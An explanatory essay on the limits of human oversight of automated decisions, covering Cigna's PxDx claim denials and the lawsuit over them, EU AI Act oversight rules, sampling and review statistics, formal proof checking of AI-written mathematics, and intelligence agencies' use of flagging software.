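In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents. They used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

In many American states, a company doctor has to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Traditionally, staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a doctor decided. Former executives said that refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims without reviewing them.

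Cigna's PxDx system made it cheap to refuse small claims. A team under Alan Muney listed the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each test or treatment. Software compared the codes on each claim with this list, rejected claims that did not match, and sent the refusals to doctors, who signed them in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna's plans for one nerve test show why this was profitable. In 2014 officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Conventional reviews at $200 each would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals would save. Before PxDx, Cigna paid claims that nobody had time to review, but afterwards it could refuse them.

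The 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 72 doctors for the two months. One doctor signed 121,000 refusals in those two months, which is about 40 hours of work at the average speed.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated only 5 percent would. If one refusal in ten was wrong and those patients appealed at the same rate as everyone else, 1,500 of 30,000 mistakes would have reached a second reviewer. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. His case shows the system could be wrong, but nobody has published what share of PxDx refusals were mistakes or how many claims the system approved.

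### What Cigna answered

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It also disputed that its doctors refused claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna's lawyers said that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the company's coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

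The dispute is partly about what the doctor was supposed to decide. If the doctor only had to decide whether a code matched the policy, software can make the comparison and a few seconds may be enough to confirm it, though the doctor then adds almost nothing. But nobody could decide whether the patient needed the test without the patient's records. A refusal can also be correct under the policy even if no doctor thought about it. Muney made this defence, saying the system found claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

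### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 federal judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director, one of Cigna's own doctors, to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the system. Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

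The judge dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the patients money for the treatments because all six had failed to allege enough facts to support it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). They later chose not to amend it. He allowed claims about how Cigna had made its decisions to proceed under a federal law on employee benefits and California's law on unfair competition. A company can therefore face a claim for failing to review a case properly even when the patient cannot show that a proper review would have ended differently. The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' account was true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

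Drozd also removed three of the six patients because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their claims. Insurers in some other lawsuits have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and patients struggle to prove otherwise, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. A letter with a doctor's signature doesn't show how long the doctor spent on the claim.

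A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). On 30 October, they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides proposed a timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) under which arguments over that request would run until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the first report, no court has decided whether Cigna broke the law.

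### The person nearest the machine

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator nearest a failure in an automated system can play a similar part. The operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

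One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The operators received much of the blame, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

Cigna's doctors fit this description only in part. Their names were on the letters, and reporters named several of them, while few patients would ever hear of the people who drew up the list. But the patients sued the company, not the doctors, so the legal risk stayed with Cigna. And unlike operators who misread a panel in an emergency, the doctors must have known they were signing for files they had not opened. That gave them a reason to object, and Elish's idea doesn't excuse them from explaining why they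 went along.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, is more worried about the rules that put people in this position. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Officials answer objections to a risky algorithm by promising that a person will have the final say. Research suggests that people are poor at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, so the promise removes the objection without preventing the mistakes. Green concludes that these rules can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame for it onto junior staff.

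He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public and its representatives would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The evidence for Green's claim about people is good, but there are exceptions. Experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment still got many cases right when the system's suggestion was wrong, and patent examiners with half the time still refused many applications. His conclusion also depends on what an agency would do without the oversight rule. The rule does harm by making the system acceptable if the agency would otherwise abandon it, but if the agency would otherwise run the system without human review, even a weak reviewer is an improvement.

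### When a named approver helps

The main reply to Elish and Green is that a named approver is still someone who has to answer for a decision and can refuse it. The California case gives this reply some support, because the legal claim over how Cigna made its decisions survived on the health plans' promise that a medical director would decide. If the plans had promised only that software would compare codes, the patients could not have claimed that a promise was broken. But the requirement didn't help the patients when Cigna refused their insurance claims. It helped only after somebody had leaked documents and lawyers had taken up the case.

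Requiring people to answer for decisions they approved can be useful even when they had no time to check them. A doctor who truthfully says she had one second per claim shows how the company refuses claims, even though she can't explain the individual refusal. This works only if she can say so safely. Two of the former Cigna doctors who spoke to ProPublica would not give their names because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements.

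Approvers who cannot tell which items are wrong gain little from the power to refuse single items. The power to refuse a whole batch is more useful because they can use it without reading anything, by declining to sign until they have the files and the time to read them. This only works if their manager does not simply pass the batch to a colleague. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared, which presumably discouraged them from stopping.

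A reviewer's refusal also has to prevent the outcome. This becomes harder when AI agents from several organisations deal with one another, because a hospital's reviewer can stop the hospital's agent but not the insurer's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure. They also argue that as agents cross organisational boundaries, the organisation that deployed them loses access to the available controls.

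The reply holds when the approver has access to the evidence, time to use it, and the power to stop the outcome without being punished. If the approver has only the duty to answer for the decision, that duty can help a later inquiry, but it doesn't protect the person whose claim is in the batch.

### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

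- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that an organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

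Neither article sets a maximum number of outputs per person or a minimum time for checking each one. Article 14 mostly binds the supplier, who designs the stop button, while the organisation that buys the system decides whether its staff handle 20 cases a day or 3,000. A lawyer could still argue that a person with one second per case is not overseeing anything "effectively", and that "support" includes enough colleagues. The argument seems reasonable, since Article 14 says oversight must suit the risks and the context of use, but no court has ruled on it.

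The clause that comes closest to addressing this problem could make it worse. It requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, for some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. There are exceptions for some police and border uses. A second check catches more errors if both people have time for it, but it doubles the number of checks. Unless the office hires more staff, each person has half as long for each match.

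Even this requirement is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

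The Act would probably not have covered PxDx, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act also exempts military systems, so it would not cover the 20-second approvals in Gaza that an Israeli officer described.

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, deals more directly with approvals given without real review. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators have said an organisation can't avoid this rule with a token review. Regulators have also said that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the result and enough knowledge to weigh the data. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further, ruling that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself count as the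 automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it.

The World Economic Forum article also warns that reviewers lose the skill to check a task once a system does it for them. Extra time would not restore that skill. The law can guarantee reviewers a chance to intervene, but it can't guarantee that they will still know when to do so. A lawyer who has spent two years approving AI-drafted contracts might have an hour for each and still not notice that a clause is missing.

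### Unread documents as a shield

A large volume of documents can protect an organisation as well as overwhelm its staff. In a lawsuit, one side can hand over so much material that the other cannot find what matters. American court rules are meant to limit this by requiring parties to produce documents either in the order they normally keep them or sorted to match the request.

Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case. At a minute a page, reading them once would take 35,000 hours, or about 17 people working full time for a year. Cigna's opponents asked for documents, and both sides agreed on the search terms and on software to help sort the results, so the volume is not evidence that Cigna set out to overwhelm them. But Cigna, a large insurer, can pay for that much reading more easily than the two remaining patients can.

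An organisation can also hold a warning that nobody has read, and later say truthfully that nobody knew. In the Rigby case, an internet company held a message that might have been decisive, and no one had told the authorities. Where a law applies only once someone is aware of a problem, an organisation can benefit from leaving warnings unread. American law, for example, requires technology companies to report child abuse material they know about, but not to look for it.

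An Australian court rejected information overload as an excuse in *ASIC v Healey* (2011). The shopping centre owner Centro had published accounts for 2007 that listed about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The directors who had approved the accounts said they had relied on managers and auditors, and pointed to the volume and complexity of the papers they received. Justice John Middleton said a board can control the information it receives, so it could have prevented an overload or taken more time to read. He held that the directors knew or should have known about the debts, and had breached their duty of care.

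The penalties were light. The chief executive paid an A$30,000 fine, the court banned the finance chief from managing companies for two years, and the other directors received no penalty beyond the public finding. The case concerned a few central documents that the law required the directors to approve personally, so a court would not necessarily treat a director as knowing the contents of every alert in a database.

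The result depends on the legal standard. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered a time limit for suing under the same benefits law that the Cigna patients rely on. The limit starts when a person has "actual knowledge" of a breach. Intel had sent an employee the relevant investment documents, but he said he did not remember reading them. The court held that receiving a document is not the same as knowing what is in it, though it still allowed evidence that someone had deliberately avoided finding out.

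Not having read a warning is a fairly good defence under a rule that requires actual knowledge, but a bad one under a rule that requires reasonable care, because the stored warning can prove that the organisation had the information it needed and did not read it. A company that installs an alerting system and leaves the alerts unopened may be in a worse position than one that never had the system, especially if it chose both the number of alerts and the number of staff to check them.

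### A test of whether approval is real

An approval is a check only if the approver would probably have refused a bad item. This requires enough time to examine the item, evidence to compare it with, and the power to refuse it. If the approver has all three and some items are bad, there should be refusals. An outsider can ask about each of these using the public evidence on PxDx.

| | ProPublica's documents and sources | Cigna's account |
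|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 1.2 seconds on average | Disputes the figure and gives no other |
| Evidence | No patient records | Codes, coverage policy and basic claim information |
| Power to refuse | Doctors signed in batches | Doctors signed off a denial if they agreed with it |
| Refusals in practice | No figure | No figure |

PxDx fails the tests of time and evidence if ProPublica's account is right. It might pass on Cigna's account if the doctors were checking only codes, but Cigna would need to show how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software.

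Average review time can mislead in both directions. If a reviewer approves 990 items in one second each and spends two hours on each of the other ten, the average is 73 seconds, although almost every item got only one second. A case left open on a screen during lunch also raises the average. And a short check can be enough for a simple question, such as whether a form has a signature, so the time available has to be compared with the measured time a proper check takes.

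Reviewers may have a link to the evidence and never open it. A record of which files they opened is better proof that they checked the evidence, though it doesn't prove they understood it. Evidence from the same source as the recommendation is also little help, since it will probably contain the same mistake.

Reviewers often have the formal power to refuse but find it hard to use in practice. Refusing may take far more work than approving, or their manager may track how many cases they clear. Even a reviewer who can easily veto any decision is a weak safeguard if they never see enough information to find a reason to refuse.

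Refusals are the hardest of these to fake by writing a policy, but, as with the approval rate for Claude Code, their number is hard to interpret without knowing the share of items that are bad. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all bad items. If 1 percent of items are bad, 1,000 items should produce about five refusals, and the chance of no refusals is less than 1 percent. If only one item in 1,000 is bad, that chance rises to about 61 percent, so a perfect record of approvals would not show whether the reviewer was checking. A reviewer who has to meet a quota can also refuse items at random.

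An approval passes only if the signer had enough time, enough evidence and enough power. If it fails, the software's decision may still have been right, but the signer can say only that the items arrived and that there was no time to check them. The manager who chose how many items each person would approve and the executive who agreed to the staffing can explain why there was no time, so a patient, a court or an inquiry should question them first. According to a former Cigna official who helped to devise the company's system, executives wondered whether such fast refusals were legal and asked the legal department, which approved the plan.

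## What can sampling, ranking and limits on volume achieve?

An organisation that cannot check every report can check a random sample, check the riskiest reports first, accept fewer reports, or use software for checks that need no judgement.

### What a random sample can prove

Suppose a system has produced 100,000 reports, and reviewers pick 300 at random, check them properly and find no errors. If 1 percent of all the reports were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The reviewers can therefore be fairly confident that the true error rate is no higher than 1 percent, a figure statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of reports checked gives a quick estimate of this bound.

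Even at an error rate of 1 percent, about 1,000 of 100,000 reports would be wrong. Larger samples lower the upper bound on the error rate, but the checking work grows in proportion to the sample size.

| Checks with no error found | Upper bound on error rate | Errors still possible among 100,000 | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 | 1,000 |
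| 26,000 | 0.01% | about 10 | 8,700 |

Sampling is a poor defence against rare disasters. Suppose 10 of 100,000 reports would each lead to a death. A sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including any of them. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, reviewers must check about 26,000, because (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 0.05. Even then, they would find only two or three of the ten on average. A 95 percent chance of finding all ten requires about 99,500 checks.

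Sampling works much better on mistakes that recur. If a system misreads dates in one report out of 50, a sample of 300 will almost certainly include an example, and one correction to the system can then prevent the mistake in all later reports.

Sampling can also estimate how common errors are without finding each one. The Israeli army reportedly accepted 20-second approvals because of results from a sample of names. That sample was large enough to estimate Lavender's error rate, but it could not show which people were on the list by mistake.

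The arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 80 percent, 300 checks that find no errors count as 240, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to 1.25 percent. A manager can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors. The sample must also be random, so a manager can't calculate a bound from reports that a supplier picked as examples. A sample taken before a software update may not apply to the new version.

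### Checking the riskiest reports first

Reviewers need far fewer checks if they know where serious errors are likely to be. Suppose the 100,000 reports concern hospital patients, and nine of the ten with deadly errors are among 10,000 that recommend a change of dose. About 2,800 random checks within that group give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the nine, compared with 26,000 checks across all the reports for the same chance of finding at least one of the ten.

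Ranking software scores every report by its estimated risk so that people can read the riskiest first. An escalation rule sends certain reports to someone with more time or authority. The rule can use the score, but it can also use the consequences of acting on the report. A rule based on consequences still works when the score is wrong. For example, a hospital can send every recommendation to stop a patient's treatment to a senior doctor, whatever its score.

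Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports contain errors and staff have time to check 1,000. Random checks would find about ten errors. If a ranking put 80 of the errors in the top 1,000, checking those reports would find all 80, but staff would not know from these checks whether the other 9,000 reports contained 20 errors or 500.

The staff have to sample the unread reports to find out how many errors the ranking missed. If 20 errors remained among the 9,000, another 300 random checks would find none of them about half the time. Finding none would show only that there were probably no more than about 90 left. The 80 errors already found would then be out of a total of at most about 170, so the staff could say only that they had probably found at least about 47% of them. Showing that the ranking had found four fifths of the errors would take a much larger sample.

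The sample also helps to improve the ranking. If people check only the reports that the software ranks highly, and the software learns only from checked reports, it gets no examples of the errors it ranks too low.

### What lawyers failed to find

In American lawsuits, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, and a large case can involve more than any legal team could read. David Blair and M. E. Maron tested how well lawyers and paralegals could search such a collection in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). The lawyers were preparing the defence in a large corporate case with about 40,000 documents, totalling some 350,000 pages. For each of 51 requests, paralegals revised a keyword search until the lawyers believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had 20 percent.

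About 79 percent of the documents the lawyers retrieved were relevant, so the searches looked successful to anyone who read the results. The relevant documents they missed used different words, such as "event", "situation" or "difficulty" for an accident. Blair and Maron discovered these documents by sampling what the searches had not returned. They sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant material, so the lawyers may have found even less than a fifth of the relevant documents.

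Computer-ranked review, which lawyers call technology-assisted review, uses examples instead of keywords. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software ranks the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones. The lawyers' later decisions improve the ranking. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared this method with people reading everything in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011). The computer-assisted teams found about 77 percent of the relevant documents on average, and the human reviewers found about 59 percent. With software ranking, people had to read only about 2 percent of the collection. However, the study used results from just two strong teams, one of them Cormack's own.

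Lawyers test such a review by sampling the discarded documents and measuring the share that are relevant, called the elusion rate. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early American decision approving computer-ranked review, involved about 3 million emails. The company wanted to review only the 40,000 top-ranked emails because of the cost. Judge Andrew Peck refused to set a cut-off before anyone had seen how well the ranking worked. Under the protocol he approved, lawyers would check 2,399 randomly chosen emails from the discarded set.

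If all 2,399 emails in the sample were irrelevant, the upper bound on the elusion rate would be about 0.125 percent. In a discarded set of nearly 3 million emails, up to about 3,700 could then be relevant. Whether that matters depends on how many relevant emails the lawyers had already found and whether the missing ones include something important. An email that repeats a known fact counts the same in the elusion rate as one that would decide the case.

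Language models can now sort documents from written instructions, without thousands of labelled examples. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers reviewing a treatment must first pick the eligible studies from thousands of search results. Christian Cao and colleagues tested a system for this in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025). It identified about 97 percent of the eligible studies, while the usual method, in which two people screen each study, identified about 82 percent. The researchers were testing their own system, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The human screeners also missed eligible studies, so their decisions are an imperfect standard for judging the software. A team using such a system on a new question would still need to check a sample of the studies it rejected, because there would be no list of correct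 answers to compare against.

### Quotas, fees and caps

An organisation that runs its own alerting system can limit the output directly. In the earlier example, seven analysts could properly check 126 reports a day, so the office could set the system to issue 126 instead of 1,000. The system would have to choose which 126, and somebody would still have to sample the rest.

Institutions that accept submissions from the public cannot do this, so some use quotas. Naito reports that in 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two submissions a month. The year before, its computer science section had stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. Two submissions a month allows 24 papers a year, more than most researchers write, so the limit mainly restrains people who submit unusually often. It doesn't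 stop the number of submitters from growing or papers from getting longer.

Fees can discourage long submissions as well as large numbers of them. The European Patent Office charges for each page after the 35th and each claim after the 15th (a claim is a numbered statement of what the patent would protect). After the office introduced its excess-claims fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In patent systems that charge for claims but in effect not for length, descriptions grew longer for two decades. Applicants respond to fees partly by moving material into the parts of the application that carry no fee.

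Naito therefore proposes a score that combines several countable features. For each feature i, the office divides the submission's count by the median for past submissions in the same field to get x_i. The score is then

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where each weight w reflects how much that feature adds to review time. Suppose the median patent application has 15 claims, 30 pages and 10 references, and every weight is 1. An application with twice as many of each scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with 150 claims but only 6 pages and 2 references scores 10, because the maximum in the formula prevents a short description from cancelling out the excess claims.

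The institution would also cap the hours its reviewers spend on submissions, for example at 100 a week, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. If a submission had a high score or exceeded the submitter's quota, a person with a verified identity would have to spend time waiting before it entered the queue, and that wait would count for only that submission. Naito prefers waiting to fees because people differ far more in how much money they have than in how much time.

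In Naito's simulation, which uses the growth model described earlier, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the proposal's effect on the workload faded within about six years. That could easily happen, since a language model can rewrite an application to fit whatever the score counts. The three-year figure is not a forecast for any real office, because the simulation relies on assumed growth rates and researchers have not tested a combined score of this type against actual review times.

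The main objection to a cap is that it can leave applicants waiting indefinitely, even though it protects reviewers' time. If submissions require 30 percent more work each year and capacity stays flat, an office that starts at its limit can admit only 27 percent of incoming work after five years. Naito replies that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing, and that an overloaded office already rations its attention by checking everything less carefully. Applicants would keep their original filing date, which matters for patents because priority depends on it.

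This reply is convincing for patents but weaker for a court case in which someone is waiting for compensation. Naito compares the proposal to hospitals, which treat the most severe cases first. But a hospital has to examine patients to know who is in danger, whereas Naito deliberately leaves a submission's subject out of the score, so a long and urgent application would wait behind short, trivial ones. A company could also gain an advantage over a lone inventor by having 200 employees do the waiting. Limits can also fail for legal reasons. In 2007 the American patent office adopted a rule that allowed 25 claims per application as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

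### What a proof checker guarantees

Mechanical checking works when software can apply a precise rule and get a definite answer. The strictest version is in mathematics, where a person or an AI system can write definitions, a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean. Whoever wrote the proof, a small program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones.

This can save a lot of reading. In September 2026 OpenAI released a claimed solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The Lean proof ran to about 230,000 lines (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). People don't need to check the reasoning in those lines themselves.

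They do need to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, because Lean can check that the proof establishes the formal theorem, but not that the theorem and definitions express what the author meant. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's later collection of manuscripts. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, roughly a shape built by joining triangles, edges and points. The Lean version omits that requirement, as its own documentation acknowledges.

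Such mismatches are fairly common even in careful work. *Paper2Lean* (2026) used AI to translate 20 research papers into Lean, and four experts compared the Lean statements with the originals. They judged 473 of the 494 statements faithful. The other 21, about 4 percent, had all passed Lean's check.

People also make these mistakes and overlook them in review. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them, which the researchers confirmed and fixed before publication. For another seven, the audits showed that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

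A correct theorem can also come with an incorrect written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a deliberately wrong argument into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorised this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The chatbot's translation used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might have believed the faulty written version.

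Bastounis and colleagues found a similar gap between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls, but the matching estimate in Lean needs five, because it uses a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The gap matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but more to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's intermediate results, which Lean may not have checked.

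### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that roughly 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs.

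Mathematicians could therefore concentrate on the theorem and its definitions when a result had a Lean proof. For the other results they had to follow the argument, and *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) notes that some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages. If each of the 722 took 40 hours to check, the whole collection would need about 29,000 hours, or 14 people working full time for a year. The task is harder than this estimate suggests, because a specialist in number theory cannot take over a manuscript on fluid dynamics.

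Some manuscripts were also hard for specialists to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and at least one to correct a citation. Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos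 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the collection. This figure counts only problems that somebody found within a day, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. Liu later reported that OSVerify, an AI system that looks for errors in proofs, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, which suggests there are many more problems. Liu helped develop the system, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Mistakes in proofs can also range from harmless slips to fatal gaps.

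Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, Infobae reports. He worries mainly about those without Lean proofs and thinks some of them contain errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how the company selected the 722.

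A random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate than any of these findings. If specialists fully checked 60 manuscripts without Lean proofs and found serious errors in six, the true rate would probably be between 4 and 20 percent. Xie's survey of 38 groups cannot provide such an estimate, because Xie chose prominent problems and looked for new ideas rather than verifying the proofs. The sample would also have to account for manuscripts that depend on one another, since one sign error invalidated three.

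A separate announcement on 26 October shows why people also have to compare a theorem with the publicity about it. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and described this as part of a million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a physics blog very critical of OpenAI, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence that the official problem description excludes. Lean could not have detected such a mismatch, because it checks only code. According to a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, physicists who assessed the proof mostly checked whether the Lean theorem matched the written claims.

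### Which errors each method misses

| Method | Most useful against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Mistakes that recur in many reports | A few disastrous reports among thousands of good ones |
| Ranking and escalation | Errors that resemble known ones, or reports with obvious high stakes | Errors that look routine to the software |
| Limits on volume | Rushed checks | Errors that reviewers would miss even with enough time, and anything useful in reports that never get in |
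| Mechanical checking | Breaches of an exact rule | A correct answer to the wrong question |

The school in Minab is a useful test case because American intelligence maps still showed it as part of a naval base. If planners had checked a random 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets, they would have had a 30 percent chance of picking the school. Nothing in the maps would have led ranking software that relied on them to put the school's file near the top. A limit on the number of targets would have helped only if reviewers had used the extra time to look at recent images. The automatic check for old imagery suggested earlier could have stopped the strike if the file recorded the imagery's date correctly.

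Combining methods helps when they fail in different ways. Random checks can reveal that a ranking overlooks one type of error, just as Blair and Maron's sample revealed relevant documents that keyword searches had missed. The proof assistant Lean can check far more steps than a person could, which leaves people free to check whether the formal theorems match the claims they are meant to support. Adding a second ranking that uses the same data as the first helps much less.

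None of these methods of checking reports can reveal a case that the system never reported. In the earlier payment example, the strict setting flagged 99 of 100 true cases and left one among nearly 10 million unflagged records. Reviewers would have to check a random 95 percent of those records to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A complaint from the victim would reveal the case with far less work, so an organisation with good software still needs people to take complaints.

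## Can AI systems do the reading for people?

Language models can try to judge which of 40 pages matters or whether a witness statement is plausible. Software that applies exact rules, such as a proof checker, can't do this. Organisations use language models to summarise material, flag items for people to look at, and approve items without a person. In each case there is something the people in charge don't see, and it differs with the use.

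### Summarising, flagging and approving

A system that summarises documents replaces each one with a shorter version. The person still knows that every document exists, but loses the details, original wording and signs of doubt that the software left out. A system that flags items picks some for a person to read in full and hides the rest. A system that approves items acts on them itself, so people see only totals unless somebody complains.

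The office in the earlier example received 1,000 reports of 600 words a day and had seven analysts. It could use an AI system in any of these ways:

| Job | What people read each day | Time needed | What they no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 1,000 summaries of 60 words | About 4 hours, with no checking | Nine tenths of the text of every report |
| Flagging | 126 full reports, checked for 20 minutes each | 42 hours | 874 whole reports |
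| Approving | Nothing | None | All 1,000 reports |

Mistakes further down the table are also harder to recover from. A reader who doubts a summary can open the original, but nothing prompts anyone to open a report that the system did not flag. If a system wrongly approves a payment, the money is gone before anyone has a reason to check.

Software that flags reports for human review is also approving the unflagged ones if they go ahead automatically. If the office acts on all 1,000 reports and people examine only the 126 that the software flagged, the software has approved the other 874. A manager could truthfully describe the software as a tool that helps staff to prioritise, although it makes most of the decisions.

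### Intelligence with "no human hands"

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite images, maps and other location data, uses software to flag items and also sends out some products that no person has touched. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, put its staff at about 16,000 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain* (2024). His successor, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

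Most of the automation NGA describes is flagging. Computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, examines a picture before an analyst does. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said it helps him to know which images to look at. NGA's own page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, describes tip-offs and alerts that go to analysts, to the people who direct satellites, and to other systems.

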